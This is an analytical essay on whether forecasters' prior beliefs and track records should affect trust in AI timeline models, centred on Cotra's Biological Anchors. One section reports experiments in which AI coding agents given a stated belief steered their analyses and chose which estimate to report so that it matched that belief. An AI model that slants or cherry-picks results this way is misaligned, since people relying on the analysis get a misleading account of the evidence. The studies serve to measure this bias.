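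Borjas and Breznau trace the gap to five decisions. Teams had to choose whether to merge the survey's questions about different programmes into one score, whether to count immigrants already in a country or those arriving each year, whether to model countries and years as separate levels, whether to use every available country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. No single decision mattered much, but certain combinations gave extreme results, and only teams whose attitude to immigration matched those results used the most extreme combinations. Borjas and Breznau calculate that these combinations account for 68 per cent of the adjusted gap. That figure is probably too high. They scored each combination by the average estimate of the teams that used it, so if only anti-immigration teams used a combination, its score is just those teams' result.

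Breznau's earlier paper concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results, based on a regression that included both the teams' attitudes and their design choices. Borjas and Breznau now think this was a mistake, because attitudes affect results through the design choices, and a regression that holds those choices fixed hides the effect. They are right if the question is whether attitudes matter at all. But someone reading a finished model already knows its design, and wants to know whether the author's attitude matters beyond that. The earlier regression showed no clear sign that it did, as one would expect if attitudes affect results only through design, though 71 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect.

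Peer review of the methods caught some of the problem. Four or five other participants scored each design from a written description, without knowing whose it was or what result it had produced, and they rated the moderates' designs highest. But the gap between the two camps stayed much the same when Borjas and Breznau gave more weight to models with better scores. They also warn that a low score doesn't make a design wrong, since the conventional designs tended to repeat the null result that every team had started from.

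### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon published a critique, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but attributed them to a coding error. The regression gives each disciplinary category its own baseline. When a category contains only one team, the baseline absorbs that team's average, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of attitudes. By their account, this silently removed 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears if the analysis uses the outcome measure and weights from Breznau's earlier paper.

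In the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics report that they estimated 84 models and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close relatives. They also distrust an effect that is near zero until someone adds a control for discipline, because such a pattern often means that the model is wrong. Borjas and Breznau had justified the control by saying that a discipline may shape both its members' politics and their methods, but according to the critics they never explained why discipline should hide the effect. In Borjas and Breznau's own check, 88 per cent of 883 models showed an effect at a looser threshold of significance. The two sides got opposite results because they disagreed about which models were worth counting, and the original experiment was about this same freedom to choose between models.

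Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see nothing to correct. In a preprint of the same reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which suggests that the critics are biased. This genetic reasoning has some weight, because we learn little when a checker who always reports failure reports it again. But people who recheck studies may also pick the ones that look weak. The data and code are public, so readers can find out, without judging anyone's motives, whether the four teams influenced the estimate.

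In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the standard of proof. The original paper put a star beside results with a p-value under 0.10, rather than the more usual 0.05, and the reply put one beside anything under 0.20. A commenter answers that economists have long used 0.10. Gelman thinks even a noisy estimate is some evidence of direction, provided that nobody has selected it, so he doesn't conclude that the effect is zero. He would rather the authors said that their data are noisy. His reading seems the fairest. The experiment is weak evidence that attitudes shift results, but the finding depends on how one classifies four teams, so it can't show by how much.

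### Experiments that assign the belief

Nobody assigned the teams their opinions, so pro- and anti-immigration teams may have differed in other ways. Experiments with AI coding agents, which write and run their own analyses, avoid this problem because the experimenter can change the stated belief and hold everything else fixed.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave 20 AI agents a pro-immigration belief and 20 an anti-immigration one. The researchers gave all 40 the same survey data and told them to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' reported estimates differed by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the 42 human teams that had taken a side. A gap of 0.8 remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship from the data.

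Because the agents logged every step, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. The groups got nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as each decided what to try next, and the final choice of which model to report widened the gap further. When simple models suggested that immigration lowers support, an anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding. A pro-immigration agent with nearly the same numbers attributed the result to differences between countries and kept adjusting its analysis. Both responses are defensible, which is why review didn't help much. Across this and three other topics, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the analyses, and analyses from both sides passed at similar rates. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40 and approved 31 by majority.

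Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result from the same survey. They prompted two kinds of agent with the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved. When explicitly told to select results that fitted the hypothesis, one kind of agent declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, though its estimates stayed about the same. The two studies may conflict because Miao's agents had to pick a single estimate out of a hundred, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates that each run produced. If so, a prior belief affects results mainly when somebody chooses the headline number, and a timeline model usually has one.

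Intending to avoid bias does little to prevent it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran AI agents on resampled data to see whether they would choose the same analysis again. On immigration data, one agent explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was statistically significant. Other agents showed no such tendency, and findings about particular AI systems soon go out of date.

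In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs a programming task and randomly varied whether a simple mistake would produce an expected or a surprising answer. Applicants were more likely to catch the mistake when the answer was surprising. Mistakes in a timeline model could survive in the same way if they produce the results its builders expect.

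### Favourite therapies and company money

Psychotherapy researchers have studied investigators' allegiance to a therapy, which is a closer parallel to community membership. An investigator has an allegiance if, for example, they developed the therapy or have long argued for it. A 2013 overview by Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many trials, and found a correlation of about 0.26 between investigators' allegiance and how well the favoured therapy did. If half of all investigators favour a therapy and results follow a bell curve, a trial by a randomly chosen supporter would give the therapy a better result than a trial by a randomly chosen non-supporter about 65 per cent of the time. With no correlation, the figure would be 50 per cent.

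Assigning patients to therapies at random doesn't stop an investigator's preference from affecting the results. The investigator can still give the preferred therapy better-trained therapists, or compare it with a half-hearted version of its rival. The association between investigators' allegiance to a therapy and its results held for different treatments and groups of patients, but it doesn't prove bias, because investigators may favour a therapy after seeing that it works. Raters also often infer allegiance from published articles, and authors whose trial went well are likely to sound enthusiastic.

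The standard source on how funding affects medical research results is a Cochrane systematic review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017. It drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results about 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions about 1.34 times as often. If 60 in 100 of the other studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 76 in 100 manufacturer-funded studies would.

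The flaws that reviewers usually check for in a trial did not explain the difference. Company studies did about as well as the others on most items and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). A company can get a good result in other ways, such as testing its drug against too low a dose of a competitor or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished, and a checklist applied to one published trial can easily miss both. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies have reason to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

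### What carries over to AI timelines

The immigration study provides the most direct illustration of how large a shift might be in years. Its raw gap was 27 per cent of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates, and its adjusted gap was 68 per cent. If defensible inputs to a timeline model gave median dates with 25 years between the same percentiles, two camps would differ by about 7 years based on the raw gap and about 17 years based on the adjusted gap. On the critics' analysis, there might be no difference.

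There are reasons to expect prior views to shift the results of timeline models more than those of trials. A drug company can choose a weak competitor to test its drug against, but it can't choose how many patients recover. No observed outcome constrained the weights Cotra gave her anchors in 2020, and the outcome that would test them may be decades away. Her model also has more parameters set by judgement than a typical trial, so expectations can affect the result in more places.

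The direction of any shift is harder to predict for AI timelines than for drug trials, because a company wants its drug to work, but it isn't obvious which date a member of the effective altruist community wants. Even in the immigration study, the preferred result isn't always clear. A commenter on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* observes that some libertarians support immigration partly because they hope it will weaken the welfare state, so a positive estimate would disappoint them. Allegiance is therefore a better comparison for Biological Anchors than industry sponsorship. Its author had no product to sell, but she may have been attached to a method or an expectation.

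A gap between groups also does not show which group is right. Either the pro-immigration or the anti-immigration teams might have been closer to the truth. The moderate teams were not a neutral standard either, since having just reproduced a null result may have kept their estimates near zero. Similarly, if effective altruists' models gave dates ten years earlier than economists' models, at least one group would be wrong on average, but finding out which would still require examining the models.

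In a City Journal article about their study, Borjas and Breznau recommend looking at many teams' findings together but add that a scientific consensus can itself be biased. An average of timeline models from one community can be biased too.

Review by like-minded people is a poor way to correct for researchers' prior views. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists each judged one of two manuscripts that differed only in their conclusions about student activists. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it reported that the activists were doing well. A recent Norwegian experiment on research about ethnic minorities had a similar result. Cotra's first reviewers may have been similarly generous to her methods.

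A real difference between groups is weak evidence about any one model. In the immigration study, attitudes, discipline, skill, experience and team size together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation among the estimates. Anyone who guessed a team's result from its politics would often have been badly wrong, and could have guessed better by checking which countries and surveys the team had used. Readers can check the inputs of Biological Anchors in the same way.

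## Track record as evidence about a source

A critic who says that a model's makers usually get dates wrong needs a record of their past forecasts, but nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is a one-time event, and that most older predictions about it were informal, with vague targets that nobody tracked. People in this dispute therefore cite track records on other subjects, such as nanotechnology, benchmark scores or company revenue.

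### Whose record counts

A critic or defender of Biological Anchors can cite the record of its author, her community or her method, and the conclusion depends on which one they cite. Cotra's recent record looks good. At the end of 2024, she and the forecaster Peter Wildeford each predicted how AI would develop in 2025. A former journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving judges both sets of predictions very accurate, except that AI companies earned much more than either expected. Her community's record is mixed, since its members took AI seriously long before most people did but have also made some spectacular mistakes. The method's record is worse, at least for the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra greatly underestimated.

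The relevant track record depends on what the reader is taking on trust. Someone who accepts Cotra's weights is relying on her judgement, so her own forecasting record is the most relevant. If the reader is instead impressed that so many people at LessWrong expect AI soon, the relevant record is how often that group has been right.

It can also be unclear who deserves credit for a successful forecast. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. If hardly anyone else expected those developments, the forecast is evidence of Kokotajlo's judgement. But one LessWrong reader wondered whether the best-informed people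 of 2021 would have found it fairly standard, as many people who follow AI found *AI 2027* in 2025. In that case it is as much evidence of their judgement as of his.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher, also took the danger seriously but put its probability this century in the low-to-mid single digits. He thought too many newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty out of respect for him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) sets out six cases from Yudkowsky's past.

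| What Yudkowsky believed or did | When | Garfinkel's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | 1999 | Wrong |
| Expected his small team to build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| Expected a few programmers with little computing power to make a sudden leap to powerful AI | 2008 | Very likely wrong |
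| Treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | By the early 2010s | Overconfident |
| Relied on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave | Mid-2010s | Overconfident, though Garfinkel later considered dropping this case |
| Did not publicly take these mistakes into account | Up to 2022 | A reason to trust his current judgement less |

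Garfinkel concluded that the record was "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He advised readers to give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, but Garfinkel thought it relevant because, like the later forecast about AI, it predicted that a new technology would probably kill everyone soon. The earlier belief was also a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

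Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would give a better impression. In the comments on his LessWrong link-post, a reader asked why he would publish something he knew to be strongly misleading. He replied that selecting failures is normally bad practice but can be fair when someone is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to tell readers about failures they haven't heard of. But a selected list can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because the same six misses could come from eight bold forecasts or from eighty.

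After the discussion, Garfinkel explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed an impression of Yudkowsky's record and picked the examples that came to mind. He conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main conclusion about how far people should defer. A commenter said the only two clear failures came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the method. He argued that in a new field, the people with clean records are mostly those who never made a big claim, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but thought readers should correct for that and then take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel replied that original thinkers don't necessarily give reliable probabilities. Someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be badly wrong about how likely it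 is, and a funder may need to know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99.

Ngo illustrated his correction with an example in which Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and every other researcher gives them 10 per cent. A reader might halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45 per cent and give it 30 per cent of the weight, for a combined estimate of about 20 per cent. Ngo considered the difference between 10 and 20 per cent small compared with the other uncertainties in making grants. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that doubling a view's share of someone's money or time from 10 to 20 per cent would be a big change.

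A reader can correct forecast dates in a similar way. If a forecaster's dates have usually been too early, the reader can move the next one later and still learn from the forecaster's reasons. To do this, the reader needs to know the forecaster's typical error, which a list of failures doesn't provide.

Other commenters wanted readers to judge the arguments directly. One said that nobody can test the main claims about AGI with simple experiments, so a reader who ignored the quality of people's reasoning would discard most of the evidence about how far to trust them. Garfinkel agreed that both arguments and track records matter, and he recommended Paul Christiano's detailed response to Yudkowsky as more useful than his own essay. But he also observed that Yudkowsky's post announcing his despair had alarmed people without offering substantial new arguments. Readers reacting to Yudkowsky's confidence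 had good reason to ask how reliable it had been.

### A former sceptic's case for the community

The former journalist who praised Cotra's forecasts went to his first effective altruism conference in 2015 and was surprised that most people there wanted to talk about AI. In an article for Vox, he worried that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. In 2026 he wrote that he had been extremely wrong. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He now trusts the people who expected transformative AI more than a decade ago "much, much more".

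His change of mind is fairly modest. When members of this community predict that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, he is now extremely sceptical, whereas he once would have dismissed the idea outright.

His examples are as selective as Garfinkel's. He remembers meeting Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's AI model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. People at the conference whose bets failed are harder to remember. He also works for a funder with close ties to the community. Still, both accounts can be true, because a community can be right about AI's importance while its most famous member predicts dates that are far too early.

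The record is also harder to interpret because some of the people who took AI seriously helped to build it. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up the development they predict. One commenter on the former journalist's post suggested that early thinking about AI safety may have made the race to build advanced AI start sooner, partly through its influence on the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, the community's forecasts succeeded partly because it helped cause what it predicted. They would be just as accurate, but weaker evidence that the same people can predict events they don't influence.

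A more sceptical commenter doubted that the community's work had made AI any safer, and pointed out that films had shown dangerous intelligent machines since the 1960s. Someone else replied that being right about AI's progress was impressive enough, whatever the community had done about the risk. This person had once found the date in Biological Anchors ludicrously optimistic, but now thought the community had been right, or even too pessimistic, about how fast AI would advance. Another commenter thought the former journalist should extend his trust to the people who now take seriously the possibility that AI systems are conscious. But whether AI systems are conscious is a different question from whether they are useful, and no outcome has tested anyone's judgement about consciousness. Trusting the community's dates also means going beyond what has been tested, though not as far, since someone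 could have been right in 2015 that AI would matter enormously and still have no idea whether it would transform the economy in 2030 or 2060.

### Forecasts that somebody has graded

Written, numerical forecasts are better evidence than remembered ones. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what happened in its first year. Taken together, the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A July 2026 note put the figure nearer 75 per cent. The scenario was too fast on either figure, and their admission of this carries some weight because they had reason to grade themselves generously.

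The overall figure combines very different results. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, while the authors' measure of how much AI speeds up AI research was far behind it.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. A reader who responded to the errors in *AI 2027* by adopting the panel's views might therefore replace forecasts that were too fast with forecasts that are too slow.

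Other gradings are harder to compare. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum graded the series' main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

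Full hits make up 48 per cent of that record, which could be impressive or poor depending on how hard the questions were. Someone who predicted every year that the best AI model would be better than last year's would almost always be right but deserve little credit. A fairer comparison needs many people to answer the same questions in advance. AI Digest ran such a survey for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a collaboration with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses the results.

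### Why a few successes prove little

The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* covers only eight predictions. Even if these were independent questions with even odds, someone guessing at random would get six or more right about one time in seven.

The questions are not independent. Predictions about data centres, training runs and benchmark scores will tend to come true together if companies keep spending heavily on chips, and may all fail if spending collapses. Under the formula for correlated models, which is only a rough guide here, eight predictions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about as much as 1.8 independent ones.

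A longer record helps less than one might expect. Even if all 69 forecasts in the State of AI Report were independent, 33 correct forecasts would be compatible with a long-run success rate from about 36 to 60 per cent. Few individual forecasters have published that many checkable predictions about AI.

### Judging old claims in hindsight

Vague forecasts cause a different problem, because people have to decide what the forecaster meant after they know what happened. Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson is an example. Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement using a deep insight to build an AI that then improves itself very rapidly. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and what AI systems would need to learn. Garfinkel thinks the enormous role of computation and data since then favours Hanson, but Yudkowsky thinks events have fit his own view better than Hanson's.

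They can disagree because the debate contained many claims, and nobody agreed beforehand which ones would decide it. Garfinkel himself says that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points, and that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written knowledge that now looks like a dead end. Alexander's praise for *What 2026 Looks Like* has a similar weakness, because he was judging whether a long story resembled events he already knew about. The story's author was also his collaborator.

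Numbers don't remove the problem entirely. One reason the AI Futures Project gave such a low score for AI's effect on research speed was that the graders had revised their estimate of the effect's absolute size, which mattered more than any slowdown in its growth. They had to estimate the outcome as well as the forecast, and a different estimate would have changed the score.

The *Situational Awareness* scorecard states now what evidence would change each verdict. This limits how far the scorer can reinterpret the predictions later, though it can't undo the scorer's original choices about what the essay had predicted.

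### Counting only what has already happened

A forecast that something will happen by a certain year can come true early, but it can't fail until the year is over. Anyone who scores such forecasts before then will therefore see too many successes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows how this distorts a forecaster's record.

Suppose there are 100 AI milestones, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening within ten years, and five happen each year. An excellent forecaster gives each milestone a 50 per cent chance, and an overconfident forecaster gives each one 90 per cent. After five years, 25 milestones have happened and the other 75 are still open. Somebody who scores only the settled questions finds that all 25 came true, so the excellent forecaster looks far too cautious.

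The Brier score is a common way to compare forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

| When someone scores the forecasts | Excellent forecaster (50%) | Overconfident forecaster (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| After five years, settled questions only | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| After ten years, all questions | 0.25 | 0.41 |

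The overconfident forecaster wins easily after five years but loses after ten, even though neither forecaster has changed, because the scorer can see more outcomes by then.

Lehmann confirmed the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every check except the last, when all the deadlines had passed. He then examined 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, of which only 35 had deadlines after he collected the data. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. Metaculus already corrects for this in its public record.

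The simplest solution is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the event has already happened. In the example, this means waiting the full ten years. Asking forecasters for a probability for each year would be better. The excellent forecaster would have given each milestone a 25 per cent chance of happening within five years, and a scorer could have compared that with the 25 out of 100 that did.

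Scoring forecasts early affects several of the arguments about AI. The former journalist's conversion rests on developments that have already happened, while the community's more dramatic predictions about the economy and human survival remain open. In the *Situational Awareness* scorecard, three of the eight predictions are marked "on track" and one is marked "wrong", so counting only those four would give a success rate of three out of four. If the Forecasting Research Institute's finding depends on milestones that arrived before the experts' deadlines, some of the apparent underestimation would appear even if the experts' probabilities were perfect. Questions with fixed dates, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025, don't have this problem.

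Early scoring is especially unfair to people who expect AI late. A 2015 forecast of human-level AI around 2080 can be proved wrong at any time before then but can't be confirmed for decades. Yudkowsky's forecasts for 2010, by contrast, could be proved wrong by 2010. So the people with the most failures may be those who named the nearest dates, and the sceptics' lack of confirmed successes is weak evidence about their judgement.

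### From benchmarks to an arrival date

Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 predicts that AI will pass a certain benchmark this year. If AGI will arrive by 2030, the chance of passing might be 90 per cent. If AGI is decades away, the chance might still be 80 per cent, because a system can do well on a test without being close to AGI. If the prediction comes true, the odds of AGI by 2030 rise by a factor of only 1.125 (0.9 divided by 0.8), so someone who began at 50 per cent should move to about 53.

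A failure would be more informative than a success. A failure has a 10 per cent chance of occurring if AGI is near and a 20 per cent chance if AGI is far off, so it would halve the odds that AGI is near, reducing the probability from 50 per cent to 33. Ten independent successes would raise the probability to about 76 per cent, but ten that all depended on the same spending on chips might raise it to little more than 53 per cent, the figure after one success.

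The benchmark result is also public, so a reader can use it without trusting whoever predicted it. The forecaster's success matters only where the reader still relies on the forecaster's judgement, for instance about how much further AI has to go after it passes the test. Skill at predicting benchmark results may not carry over to that question. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can give accurate probabilities for short-term, well-defined questions and poor ones for long-term, vague questions such as when AGI will arrive. Lifland's first place in a RAND forecasting programme, for example, is good evidence of skill, but nobody knows how much of that skill applies to AGI. Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more here. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI's arrival, in which experts' forecasts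 were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed.

Even the grading of *AI 2027* doesn't establish how far to move its dates. If every later event slipped in proportion, one predicted for April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in about May 2028 at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, or December 2027 at 75 per cent. But much of the scenario's later speed comes from AI accelerating AI research, and the events of 2025 could test only the beginning of that process. The dates could slip much further if this feedback is weaker than the scenario assumes, or AI could make up the lost time if it is stronger. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by the end of 2025, and they regard such revisions as healthy.

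Near-term results are most useful when rival models make different predictions about them. Two models that predict the same benchmark scores for next year will both look accurate if those scores appear, even if one predicts AGI in 2035 and the other in 2060. But if one predicts that the length of the tasks AI can complete will double every four months and the other predicts that it will double every year, twelve months of measurements could show which was closer, regardless of who built the models.

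## The error in Biological Anchors and what explains it

Cotra's 2020 report projected how fast spending, chip prices and algorithms would change. Several years of measurements have since revealed one large error and a few smaller ones in those projections. We can therefore test the argument from origins by asking what error someone who knew only Cotra's community and employer would have expected.

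### Projected and measured growth

In his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared Cotra's and Davidson's projections with Epoch AI's measurements. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, which Alexander finds impressive because it meant more or less predicting the boom in data centres. They ignored the possibility of longer training runs. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress. They expected better algorithms to make computation go about 30 per cent further each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 200 per cent, or three times as far.

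Small differences in yearly growth become large over decades. Alexander puts the distance that AI had to cover from 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². At a constant rate, the number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Starting from 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second gives 2032. Cotra's median was later, at 2052, because growth in her model slows when spending settles into doubling every two years and again when spending reaches its ceiling.

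The 3.6 figure may be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same number for Epoch AI's measurement of growth in physical computation alone. He took the comparison from a 2025 report card by John Crox. *Takeoff speeds update*, a LessWrong post that appears to be Crox's original, evaluates Davidson's model rather than Cotra's and reports a wider gap, between projected growth of 2.5-fold a year and measured growth of about 12-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at the projected rate and 11 years at the measured rate.

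Effective compute grew much faster than projected on either set of numbers, but the share of the error due to the algorithmic input depends on which set is used. If the projection was 3.6-fold growth a year, that input accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. If it was 2.5-fold, the input accounts for only about half, and the rest comes from physical computation, which grew four- or fivefold a year instead of roughly twofold.

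Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes even the idea of effective compute as helpful but oversimplified. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year and argues that they measure different things, so their agreement confirms little. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher estimate. It tracks the least computation anyone has used to reach a given level of capability, which fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. At the low end, *Takeoff speeds update* assumes 1.5-fold in its most conservative scenario, because some critics think Epoch AI's method overstates progress. Even that is above Cotra's 1.3, so it is fairly clear that she underestimated the rate, but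 not by how much.

### How Cotra chose the algorithmic input

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation six leading image-classification networks from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that the running time of software for a standard kind of optimisation problem had halved every 13 months for two decades.

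Cotra knew of one other systematic study, a 2013 paper by Grace on six fields. She decided not to examine it in detail because most of it predated modern machine learning and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. Christiano told her the paper was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened these times for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark such as sorting pictures, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come from improvements made for other purposes. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. A commenter copied out her settings in a discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The requirement halves every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution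 anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total gain at a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in these choices and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction.

The table shows how much the adjustment matters. Physical computation grows about 2.8-fold a year in every case, the rate implied by Alexander's figures, and only the algorithmic input changes.

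| Source of the algorithmic input | Halving time | Yearly gain | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's projection, as Alexander summarises it | 32 months | 1.3-fold | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown's result, unadjusted | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 18 |
| The same result, adjusted equally far the other way | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's measurement | 7.6 months | 3-fold | 13 |

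The algorithmic error totals about nine years. Cotra's adjustment accounts for about four, and the other five were already in the study she started from.

Alexander attributes the study's low figure to the task it used. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, where many remain. By 2019, the study's task of matching a network from 2012 was easy, unlike improving the best AI systems.

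The study itself contained a hint of this. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found faster improvement for some transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3. The reader still sympathized somewhat with Cotra's caution, and asked whether anyone knew of other research on the question.

### The arrival date is still open

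In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in two and a half years instead of about 25. That hasn't happened, so nobody can yet say how far off her date was.

Alexander thinks a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with other people's current forecasts, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Many of those forecasts are about AGI, which could arrive years before it transforms the economy. Outside his circle, a date around 2050 is still ordinary. It was the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2026, even for AGI. One person who replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought 2050 was still reasonable for Cotra's definition and gave a median of about 2045.

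Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 after Crox entered Epoch AI's numbers, and Alexander says this matches the current mood. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, however, the new growth rates alone move the date of full economic automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift comes from a second change, an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. This estimate reduces the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The two changes together give late 2028, and 2030 is the mean across scenarios with faster and slower progress.

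The post concedes that the 2.5 per cent is hard to ground in evidence. This figure is a new judgement parameter, so readers have as much reason to ask about the author's expectations with the corrected model as they had with Cotra's. An author who thought AI could do only a tenth as much research would get a later date from the same measured growth.

No one has scored Cotra's anchors either, because nobody knows how much computation a transformative model will need. Alexander considers the shortest horizon refuted, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. He also doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years, and cites the AI Futures Project's guess that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. But he adds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change Cotra's result, because the extreme anchors roughly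 cancel out. He can't tell whether they do so by good design or by luck.

### What each explanation predicts

If Cotra leaned towards early dates, as critics of her community might expect, her doubtful inputs should have made transformative AI look easier to reach than the evidence warranted. The inputs we can score made it look harder. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, and smaller errors added to it.

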